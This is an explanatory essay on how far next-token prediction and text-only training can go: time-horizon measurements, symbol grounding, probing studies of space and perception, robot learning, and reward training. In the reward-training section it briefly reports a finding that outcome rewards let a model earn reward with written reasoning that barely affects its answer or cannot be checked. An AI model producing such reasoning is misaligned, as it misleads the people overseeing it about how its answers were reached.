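The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, was about five hours.

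The time horizon in METR's original chart doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article reports that METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

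Under LeCun's formula, a model is unlikely to complete such long tasks unless e is tiny. If a 12-hour task took 100,000 tokens, a 50% success rate would require fewer than one fatal error per 100,000 tokens. Models probably achieve this more by repairing mistakes than by avoiding them, as when a coding agent reads an error message and fixes its program.

The exact horizons are uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that it is this wide partly because the old test had too few long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

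Tenfold increases in task length, measured by how long the tasks take people, also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI models than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

A 50% success rate is also far from reliable. If failures occurred at a constant rate, a model with a 12-hour horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 10 minutes. Failures don't occur at a constant rate, so the real figure could be higher or lower. Still, the 99% figure matters more than the 50% one to someone who needs a job done without supervision.

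Models have improved less on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier to apply.

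Language models' success on long tasks shows that a system that writes one token at a time doesn't have to fail because its errors accumulate. But developers also trained these models with rewards for their own attempts, so this success doesn't show that copying alone is enough to prevent such failures.

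## How much about the physical world can be learned from text?

Software is well suited to a learner without a body, because programs consist of text. A model trained only on documents has never seen, held or tasted a physical object such as a coconut. Its training data includes many descriptions of coconuts, but researchers disagree about how much it can learn from them.

### The dictionary and the octopus

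In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a computer program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary. Every definition consists of more Chinese words, so looking them up never leads to a horse or a river. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes him asking how the meaning of symbols could be "intrinsic to the system" and not "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He proposed tying some symbols to the senses, through representations of how things look or feel and of the features that members of a category share.

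*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He hoped that combining them with neural networks would solve the problem. A language model is a neural network, but one that learns only from text still gets only symbols, so Harnad's argument suggests that it couldn't pick out the coconut from a row of objects.

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) applied this reasoning to language models with a story about an octopus. Two people, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it gradually learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with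 it. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it can only reply with vague encouragement. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus can't help.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker wants to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. A corpus contains only the words, so on this definition a text-only model can't learn meaning, however well it performs. They also predict that a text-only system will fail a sufficiently sensitive test, no matter how much text it reads, because people always have new things to say and the system can't memorise a reply to all of them. GPT-2 gave an unhelpful reply, "You're not going to get away with this!", when they asked it for help with a bear.

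The prediction about the octopus is less convincing than the definition. A system doesn't have to memorise replies if it can learn regularities that also hold for new questions. The octopus also had less informative text to learn from than a language model does. Two people who both know what a coconut is have little reason to explain it, but a training corpus includes botany textbooks, recipes and advice on surviving bear attacks.

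Bender and Koller reply that the quantity of text is irrelevant, but the kind of text does seem to matter. In another of their examples, they predict that a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub could not work out what a new program does, because it has never seen a program's output. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should produce from a given input. Bender and Koller agree that a learner could then conceivably learn the meaning of Java, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise unit tests. A next-token predictor may not need this help, because working out the right output improves its prediction of the test. Ordinary writing is full of similar records of what an action leads to, such as a recipe's warning about what happens to custard over a high heat.

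They also cite studies in which Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds by listening to a person in the room but not to television or radio. These studies are good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about a language model, which reads far more words than any child hears.

### How the world gets into word statistics

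The main reply to Harnad and to Bender and Koller is that people mostly write about the world, so the world affects which words they use together. A model that learns to predict those words may recover some of the world's structure without observing it.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out how this happens for the months of the year. They measure the association between two words roughly as follows:

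association = log [P(both words together) / (P(first word) × P(second word))]

Suppose "January" and "February" each appear in 1% of passages. If the words occurred independently, they would appear together in 0.01% of passages. If they actually appear together in 0.04%, the ratio of actual to expected is 4, and the association is the log of that ratio, about 1.4. Karkada and colleagues found that in real text the association between two months depends almost entirely on the time between them. April and May are about as closely associated as January and February, and both pairs are more closely associated than January and July.

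Word embeddings are simple models that give each word a vector, or list of numbers, and learn vectors whose products match how strongly the words are associated in text. Karkada and colleagues prove that if the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the yearly cycle, the vectors for the twelve months must form a loop, with December next to January. They found the same loop inside large language models. The same reasoning explains why the vectors for historical years lie along a curve, and why researchers can read a city's latitude and longitude from its vector.

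The loop remained even after every sentence that mentioned two months was deleted, so text can contain a fact that no sentence in it states. This is possible because many other words also depend on the season. "Snow", for example, often appears near both "January" and "February", which is enough to put the two months close together.

### Reading a map out of a model

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Meta's Llama-2 language models. They used pretrained versions with no post-training, so their results show what next-token prediction can teach by itself.

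As a network processes a place name, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a formula that predicts a fact from those numbers:

predicted latitude = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + constant

The a's are the activations. The largest Llama-2 model has 8,192 of them per layer. The w's are weights, which the experimenters fit using places whose latitude they know. They then use the same weights to predict the latitude of other places. If the predictions are good, the activations contain information about latitude in a form that is easy to extract.

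Gurnee and Tegmark did this with 39,585 places around the world. They scored the probe by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. With the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places worldwide and 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 for places in New York City, most of which are obscure. Probes could also predict dates, with an R² of 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died and 0.75 for the dates of newspaper headlines.

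A high score doesn't prove that the model has anything like a map, because the activations might record only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn the coordinates of the middle of France and assign them to every French town. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving whole countries out when they fitted the probe. On an error measure where random guessing scores 0.5, the error for those countries rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe put them in roughly the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents space itself.

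Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, is more sceptical. Barenholtz fitted the same kind of probe to word embeddings, which record only which words tend to appear near which, and got an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. These embeddings are handicapped because they can't distinguish two people with the same name. When Barenholtz used a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, the score for years of death matched that of the smallest Llama-2 model. The language models did better than the word embeddings mostly at getting the right country or century. Every method was poor at ordering places within a country or years of death within a century.

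Barenholtz's result weakens the claim that language models build a map but supports the claim that text contains at least a rough one. Even a crude record of which words appear together is enough to place Lyon nearer to Paris than to Lima, though finer detail is much harder to recover.

### Colours, sounds and tastes

Colour is a harder test than location, because people write down the coordinates of places but rarely how similar two colours look. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested BERT and two similar models. These models also learned only from text, but by filling in missing words or spotting replaced ones instead of predicting the next word.

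In one of their methods, they ranked all pairs of 18 common colour words by how similar the colours look to people, then again by how similar the model's vectors for the two words were. The agreement between the two rankings is 1 if they match completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. BERT scored 0.24 when the words appeared in matched sentences, and a simple word embedding scored 0.23. Both scores are modest but better than chance. The models had learned which colours belong together, such as violet, purple and lavender, but not reliably the order within such a group.

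Their second method was a linear probe that predicted a colour's position in a standard colour space. For BERT, the probe explained up to 76 percentage points more of the variation than it did after they shuffled the colours. For plain co-occurrence counts, the figure was 70 to 72 points, so most of the colour information was already in the simplest statistics of the text.

Later models could answer questions about similarity directly. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) asked three GPT models to rate the similarity of two stimuli from 0 to 1, after showing them three examples of human ratings. The best correlations with people's judgements were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and colour, 0.57 for spoken consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of musical instruments. The score for consonants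 is better than it looks, because the ratings of two groups of people correlated at only 0.46.

The researchers gave the models each colour as a hex code, which specifies its amounts of red, green and blue light, so the models could judge similarity partly by comparing numbers. But that can't fully explain their success, because they also rated notes an octave apart as more similar than notes slightly closer together. People hear notes an octave apart as especially similar too, and the models had presumably learned this from writing on music. Taste and timbre have no obvious numerical scale, which may be one reason the models did worse on them.

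Marjieh and colleagues also tested whether the language of the question affects GPT-4's answers. Russian has separate basic words for dark and light blue, and GPT-4 divided the colours between those words much as Russian speakers do. Its English answers sometimes differed from people's. For example, it called 46 of 330 colour samples turquoise, whereas people used that name for 15.

### Rating thousands of words

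Colours and musical notes are a small part of what people know about the physical world. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covered much more of it by comparing models' ratings of about 4,400 English words with human ratings.

The human ratings came from two existing collections with more than 4,300 participants in total. Seven of the scales, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a word's meaning is, weren't tied to a particular sense or movement. On six others, participants rated how much they experience what the word refers to through touch, hearing, smell, taste, sight or sensations inside the body. On the last five, they rated how much they experience it through actions of the legs, arms, mouth, torso or head. For example, a participant might rate how much they experience a flower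 by smelling it, or by moving their torso.

Xu and colleagues gave four models nearly the same instructions as the human participants. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. When asked how much they experienced something, the models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much human beings experience it. The models were therefore predicting people's answers, while the participants described their own experience.

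People don't agree perfectly about such things, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between individual people as a benchmark. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agree with one another.

| Model | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM (text) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
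| GPT-4 (text and images) | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini (text and images) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues also compared words by their whole profiles of ratings. "Pasta" and "roses" may both score high for smell, but "pasta" is more like "noodles" once sight and taste count too. For the OpenAI models, agreement with people on these profiles was only slightly lower for the senses than for the general scales, and much lower for movement. For the Google models, it was much lower for both the senses and movement, with no clear difference between the two. The evidence that models match people least well on movement therefore comes mainly from the OpenAI models.

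GPT-4's results don't suggest that movement can't be learned from text. Its ratings of how much a word involves the hands and arms correlated with the human average at 0.66, slightly higher than the 0.64 for its ratings of how exciting a word is. Its largest shortfalls were in hearing and torso movements. Xu and colleagues collected the OpenAI models' ratings in 2023, and current models are far stronger. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) made a similar comparison and also found that larger models came closer to human ratings than smaller ones.

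### What did images add?

Xu and colleagues asked whether the models trained on images improved most where images should help. They measured how closely people's ratings on each scale track their ratings for sight. Ratings of how easily people can imagine a thing track sight closely, for example, while ratings for taste barely track it at all. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 more on scales that track sight more closely, and this explained 70% of the differences in improvement between scales. For Gemini and PaLM it explained 26%. Agreement on touch also improved, perhaps because people can often see how something would feel.

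This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on images, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4 also improved on taste, which images can hardly explain. GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people on taste was 2.8 standard deviations below the agreement between people, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. Xu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3, which works only with text, did about as well as GPT-4. In Marjieh and colleagues' study of similarity judgements, GPT-4 was better than the other models at judging colours, but it had improved just as much on pitch and taste, so they credit better training on text.

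To isolate the effect of images, somebody would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes images. Images do clearly add one ability, since a model trained on captioned photographs can point to the dog in a new photograph, which Harnad's dictionary reader can't do.

### Rating a word is not using it

A student can memorise that lemons are sour and still forget it when planning a meal. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) found a similar failure to use learned knowledge in 21 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave each model abstract words, such as "justice", and asked it to list the properties or situations that came to mind. They sorted the answers into categories such as sensation and movement, emotion, social life and word association.

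The models listed more word associations than people and fewer emotions and inner states. They included sensation and movement about as often as people overall, but for different words. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Neither larger models nor models trained on images did better. When Chlapanis and colleagues had the models rate words on given scales instead, the gap between the best model and people was only about 0.1, and larger models came closer to people. So the models have much of the information but don't produce it where people would.

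This doesn't necessarily make them less competent. Someone who thinks of courts when they hear "justice" understands the word as well as someone who thinks of anger. A better test would have the model solve a problem using what it knows about space or physical things.

The evidence from such tests is mixed. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski et al., 2026) recovered geographic order from the outputs of recent commercial models, but it also cites earlier work in which no model could reason reliably about north, south, east and west. A model can encode roughly where places are and still reason poorly about directions. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, whose games take place on a grid, is a real achievement in spatial reasoning for a system without a body. But the score isn't evidence of what text alone can teach, because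 OpenAI also trained the model with rewards, and the leading models now learn from images too. The games' coloured grids are also much simpler than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

### People who lack a sense or a kind of movement

According to research that Xu and colleagues review, people blind from birth understand and respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do. They can't have learned about colour by seeing it, so much of this knowledge has to come from language. A blind person hears that blood and ripe tomatoes are red, and that orange is closer to red than to blue, and can infer a good deal from such remarks. Marjieh and colleagues think their own results further support the idea that language can convey this kind of knowledge.

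Some children with cerebral palsy who have never walked, spoken or handled objects easily still come to understand speech well, so a child doesn't need normal control of their limbs to learn a language. Others have serious difficulties with language, but these are hard to interpret because the brain injury that limits a child's movement can also affect language directly.

Both cases show that a person can learn without a particular channel, but a language model trained on text lacks all of them. Someone who is blind can feel the shape of a tomato, smell it and walk over to pick it up, so when a friend calls it red, they can connect the word to a familiar object. They can also ask the friend about an object they are both holding. A child who can't walk sees and hears, feels hunger and pain, and can usually direct other people's attention. Xu and colleagues suggest that partial access to the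 senses may be enough to learn about much of human experience, but nobody can test a person with no access at all.

Xu and colleagues also mention that damage to the brain's motor cortex impairs people's ability to process action words. This suggests that people normally use their movement system to understand words like "kick". A learner that never had such a system might still understand them in some other way.

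### Is the gap one of data or of embodiment?

Text is a good source of information about things that affect which words people use together, such as the order of events, the rough location of cities, how colours are grouped and whether something is pleasant. It is a poorer source for fine spatial detail, and for sensations and movements that people rarely describe, such as the finger movements used to tie shoelaces.

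Xu and colleagues suggest that models may have done worst on movement because people don't write about it enough, or because knowledge of movement depends on having a body. Better records should close the gap if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

The first explanation looks better for ratings of words. GPT-4 had no more of a body than GPT-3.5, yet its ratings were much closer to people's on taste, touch and the use of the hands. Even Bender and Koller's argument is mainly about data. They object to training on text alone, but accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs or other records of the world. That wouldn't require a body, although they also think children need interaction with other people to learn language.

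A learner with a body may still need far less data. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text, whereas a child learns what a flower is from a few flowers. The case for embodiment remains strong if "needing" a body only means needing far more data without one.

Knowing about a movement is also different from being able to make it. A model can learn from text that eggs break easily and should be held gently. But picking one up requires a particular force at each moment, adjusted if the egg starts to slip, and cookbooks don't list those forces. A sensor on a person's hand could record them, though, so even here the model might need a different kind of data rather than a body.

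## Can this kind of training control a robot?

"Next-token prediction" usually refers to both a training target, predicting the next item in a sequence, and a kind of data, text. But the items can also be readings from a robot's joints and the commands sent to its motors. Researchers can therefore use robots to test the target and the data separately, either by training a model with the same target on recordings of movement or by connecting a model that learned from text to a robot.

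### Predicting the next movement

In *Humanoid Locomotion as Next Token Prediction*, Radosavovic, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on recordings of movement. Their robot, Digit, is a humanoid 1.6 metres tall that weighs 45 kilograms. A recorded walk contains the robot's sensor readings, such as its joint angles, and its motor command at each moment. The network learns to predict the next readings and command from the previous 16 time steps.

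A joint angle can take any value, so the network predicts a number instead of giving a probability to each entry in a vocabulary. The loss for each number is:

loss = (predicted value − recorded value)²

If the network predicts a knee angle of 30 degrees and the recorded angle is 32, the loss is the squared difference, 4. As in the example of the thirsty animal, the squared difference amounts to a negative log probability on a bell curve, so this loss is closely related to the loss for text.

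The recordings came from four sources:

- A network that had learned to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation supplied 10,000 walks of ten seconds each, with both sensor readings and commands.
- The manufacturer's own controller supplied 20,000 simulated walks. Its commands had a different format, so the researchers kept only the sensor readings.
- A motion-capture collection supplied about 1,000 recordings of people standing, walking and running.
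- YouTube videos supplied more human movement, after software had estimated each person's pose in three dimensions.

People and robots have different proportions, so the researchers calculated the robot poses that best matched the human ones. Only the first source included usable commands. For the other sources, they put a placeholder where each command should be and excluded the network's prediction at that point from the loss. The network could therefore learn from a video how a walking body moves next, and learn from the first source which commands produce such movements.

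Digit then walked around San Francisco for a week, on concrete, asphalt and tiled plazas, with no training outdoors. The researchers compared networks in simulation, where they told the robot how fast to walk and turn and measured how far it strayed from the ideal path. The new network strayed less than the reinforcement-learning network whose walks it had copied. Across 14 versions of the model, those that predicted better also tended to walk more accurately, with a correlation of 0.87. Ordinary behaviour cloning trains a network to predict only commands. Training this network to predict sensor readings as well reduced the error from 0.335 to 0.305.

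The robot could also walk backwards. None of the recordings with commands showed this, but the manufacturer's controller did walk backwards in its recordings, which makes the result less surprising.

So next-token prediction can teach a motor skill to a network that never practises it. But every command in the training data came from another network that had learned from billions of samples in simulation, much as GPT-4's training text came from people who had already learned from experience. The experiment also covers only walking, which repeats the same few movements.

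### Giving GPT-4 a body

Yoshida, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *From text to motion*, connected GPT-4 to a humanoid robot called Alter3 without training GPT-4 on any robot data. Alter3 has 43 movable axes in its face and body, driven by compressed air. When a user types "take a selfie", GPT-4 first writes about ten lines describing the action and the accompanying facial expression. It then turns each line into code that sets particular axes to values between 0 and 255.

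The researchers asked 124 people to rate from 1 to 5 how well nine of these performances expressed the action. The selfie scored 2.7, an imitation of a ghost 3.4, and a cinema-goer who realises he is eating his neighbour's popcorn 3.9. Random movements with made-up labels scored significantly lower. GPT-4 had evidently learned from its training data what people do in such situations, in what order, and how their faces look.

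The language model had not learned how Alter3's body works, so the researchers had to write out what each joint does, for example that a value of 255 lowers the eyebrows and 0 raises them. The robot also couldn't detect how high it had raised its hand. A person watched it play guitar and gave corrections such as "raise the left arm." After about five corrections, the performance scored 4.2.

This test didn't require precise movement, because a gesture succeeds if people recognise it, even if the hand is a few centimetres out of place. Alter3 can't walk and is poorly suited to grasping, so the experiment provides little evidence about balance or force. Yoshida, Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the body gives meaning to GPT-4's symbols. But the robot's cameras were off in the rated performances, so GPT-4 sent commands to the body and got no sensations back.

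### Models that output motor commands

A vision-language-action model combines the two approaches. Developers take a model that has already learned from images and text and train it further to output motor commands. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "peel vegetables", and predicts the next 50 commands, which is one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the model predicts again. Training raises the probability of the recorded commands, so this is also behaviour cloning.

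The recordings include people operating robots by remote control, videos of people doing tasks, and robots' own attempts, many of which failed. To keep the model from copying the failures, the developers labelled recordings with their speed, their quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot works, its prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. A prompt that implies success can thus lead a model to imitate the better examples in its training data, as Conjecture argued for text. In a laundry-folding test, adding lower-quality recordings kept improving the model with these labels, but could make it worse without them.

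Ai and colleagues report that their model's success rate often exceeds 90% on tasks in the training data and is 60% to 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The model followed instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had never seen. It also folded shirts on a large industrial robot, though all its recordings of folding came from smaller robots. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who were also trying this on the large robot for the first time. Ai and colleagues admit that their data set is too big for them to be sure which tasks are new.

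Such models have done worse in tests by other groups. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), an earlier model from the same company, π0.5, averaged about 24% on unseen tasks in simulation. In *WorldEdge* (2026), five learned policies fully completed none of their tasks in simulated houses. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) attributes the limited performance to the amount and variety of robot data, which is much harder to collect than text.

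### What practice on the robot adds

Copying also leaves a robot slow and prone to repeating the same mistakes. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by letting the robot practise. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake, as in DAgger. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is done, which shows whether an action brought the robot closer to finishing. The policy then trains on all the attempts, with each action labelled good or bad, and is prompted for good actions when the robot is put to work.

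With this practice, the robot made more than twice as many espressos per hour and folded varied laundry more than twice as fast. Its failures on these tasks fell by about half. In one test, the policy learned by copying demonstrations often folded a T-shirt with the collar the wrong way round. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no new demonstrations, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

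Physical Intelligence later added recordings of this practice to the training data of π0.7, which then matched the specialised models without practising the tasks itself. This is roughly how Branwen's catbot was supposed to get its skills.

### General-purpose models return

Alter3's successors can see what they are doing. In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra control of a real two-armed robot through a set of software tools. With no training for the tasks, it scored 80.5 out of 100 on 19 tabletop tasks. π0.5 scored 47.75, even after training on ten hours of demonstrations for each training task. GPT-6 Astra had depth cameras and π0.5 didn't, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because removing depth in simulation lowered GPT-6 Astra's score only from 55.8 to 55.0. Both did worst on unseen tasks, where GPT-6 Astra scored 8 out of 20 and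 π0.5 scored 4.

General-purpose models are improving at this quickly. *VIA* (2026) reports success rates of 38%, 73% and 100% with three successively stronger OpenAI models, none of which the researchers had modified for robots.

It is less clear how much of this is motor skill. GPT-6 Astra chooses where the gripper should go, and a tool written by engineers works out the steps in between and stops if the arm gets stuck. In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined what the model itself contributes. When they asked it for joint angles, it produced them directly only about 30% of the time, and otherwise wrote code to calculate them from the gripper's position. Its success rate fell when it had to specify the whole path of a movement. Removing the robot's wrist camera cut success from 65% to 30%, while sharper images raised it from 65% to 83%. They conclude that the model relies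 more on judging where things are than on generating detailed movements.

Controlling a robot this way is also slow and expensive. In Yuan and colleagues' simulated tests, an attempt cost $21.29 on average, and the average score took about 43 minutes to reach 25 out of 100. Such a robot can put a cup on a shelf but is too slow to catch one. Yuan and colleagues also found that the model still has trouble coordinating two arms.

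### How much has a child seen?

Yann LeCun thinks language models learn from the wrong data. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports on a talk in which he said that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. Rough arithmetic makes this plausible. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes per second, that is about 115 terabytes, while a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, at 3 bytes each, is 60 terabytes.

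Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what a child sees is nearly the same as what it saw a moment before, while text repeats itself much less. Children who are blind from birth get none of this data and still learn a great deal about the physical world.

Robot developers now have recordings on a similar scale. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model that learned from more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements, over six times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. The model succeeded in 57.4% of attempts on a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports competitive results on the same benchmark with only 6,000 hours of robot recordings that included commands, plus 120,000 hours of plain video. That result supports LeCun's view that a machine can learn a lot about movement by watching. But large amounts of data evidently aren't enough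 to make these systems learn as efficiently as children do.

LeCun left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds "world models", which predict how a situation will change. Ideally, a world model predicts the result of each action a system might take, so that the system can compare actions before choosing one. *La-JEPA* (2026) describes a robot policy of this general kind, which predicts a compressed description of what comes next. It averaged 93.7% on a simulated benchmark, compared with 93.4% for one about three times its size. The smaller policy is more efficient, but it still learned from recorded demonstrations. LeCun argues against relying on text, but a system could follow his proposal without having a body while it learns.

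### Learning to drive

LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles by June 2026, and the company's own analysis found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Those figures don't show how much training the cars needed, but nobody has built a car that learns to drive safely from 20 hours of practice.

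A teenager who learns to drive with 20 hours of practice has already spent about 17 years seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do, and is still not a very safe driver. Waymo's cars avoid collisions better than most people do, and they aren't afraid of getting hurt, so this skill doesn't require that drive.

But the cars' skill is narrower. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A new driver would probably have understood why the police were there. The cars failed at understanding the situation more than at steering, and that kind of knowledge is common in text.

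### Body, recordings or neither?

A machine can learn a motor skill without having a body of its own. Digit's network learned to walk entirely from recordings, and π0.7 folded shirts with a robot without any recordings of that robot folding. But a real or simulated body had to produce the recordings they learned from, and nothing yet replaces such recordings well for quick or delicate work. For slow tasks that depend mainly on putting things in the right place, a model can manage without robot training for the task, as GPT-6 Astra did, if it can see and engineers supply the software that moves the arm.

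Practice on the actual robot still makes it much faster and more reliable. The robot needs people's help to practice, but it doesn't need hunger or curiosity. Amin and colleagues' robot explored mostly through human corrections and randomness in its own policy, and staff judged each attempt and set up the next one.

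## What does training on rewards add to copying?

Practice helps both robots and language models, and developers now give the leading models a lot of it. GPT-4's training on human feedback hardly changed its exam scores, which is evidence for Branwen's claim, but later models are much weaker evidence. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so when it solves a research-level mathematics problem, we can't conclude that copying human text was enough.

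### Rewards for pleasing people and rewards for being right

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This reward measures what people like, and people may like a confident answer that is wrong.

For some tasks, a program can check the answer without asking anyone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, mentions correct solutions, passed software tests, valid proofs and simulator scores. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. A simple version works like this:

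1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight. They differ because the model picks each token at random, according to its probabilities.
2. A program gives each answer 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training procedure subtracts the group's average from each reward. If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
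4. It then makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those numbers, and moves on to another problem.

Training on rewards treats a whole solution as one episode, whereas copying can be written as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes. Reward training therefore reinforces the first line of a proof if the whole proof works. The model also learns from prefixes it wrote itself, including those with mistakes.

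Rewarding a right answer reinforces a pointless step as much as the step that solved the problem. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) adds that a model can earn the reward with written reasoning that has little influence on its answer, or that is too vague for a reader to check.

With this method, the model also learns nothing from a problem it never solves. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the weights don't change. Karpathy's web agents, which pressed keys at random, had the same trouble until engineers built them on pretrained models.

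### A good method that is rare in the data

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) uses a small puzzle to study how the two kinds of training work together. The puzzle asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. For 10110 the answer is 1, or yes. Looking at only part of the string doesn't help, because changing any bit reverses the answer. But you can solve the puzzle easily one bit at a time, by keeping a running answer that starts at 0 and reversing it at each 1. For 10110, the running answers are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1.

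The training data mixed short solutions, which gave only the bits and the answer, with long ones, which also gave the running answers. Tsilivis and colleagues think of the internet as a similar mixture, where careful demonstrations exist but may be rare.

In one experiment, a small network learned by next-token prediction from strings of 50 bits and their solutions, a quarter of which were long. After about ten million examples, it still got only half its answers right when it always output its most likely token, which is no better than chance. But it had learned the long method. When it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, it wrote a long, correct solution about a quarter of the time, matching the share of long solutions in its training data.

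The choice between the two methods comes after the first token. In a long solution, that token is just a copy of the first bit. In a short one it is the final answer, which the network can only guess, so it matches the first bit half the time. Suppose p is the share of long solutions in the data. Among the solutions whose first token matches the first bit, the share that are long is:

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

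If p is 0.25, this comes to 0.4. Stopping is then more likely than carrying on, so the network stops, and its answer is a guess. Carrying on becomes more likely only when p is above 1/3, and the networks' accuracy jumped at about that point.

Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the network writes solutions, a program discards the wrong ones, and the network trains on the rest. This is the same filter as in the driving example, but applied to the network's own solutions. Long solutions are always right and short ones, which are guesses, are right half the time, so the filter keeps all the long solutions and half the short ones. The share of long solutions rises from p to 2p/(1 + p). One round takes it from 0.25 to 0.4, which is above the threshold. Starting from 1%, six rounds would be enough, because each round doubles the odds of a long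 solution.

In the experiments, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 50% to 100% with very few extra examples, and the network's answers grew from one token to 50. Starting it too early sometimes failed, because the network hadn't yet learned the long method well enough. With only 11 or 12 bits, next-token prediction eventually succeeded on its own, so in principle the network could have learned the answer for longer strings directly, given enough data and time.

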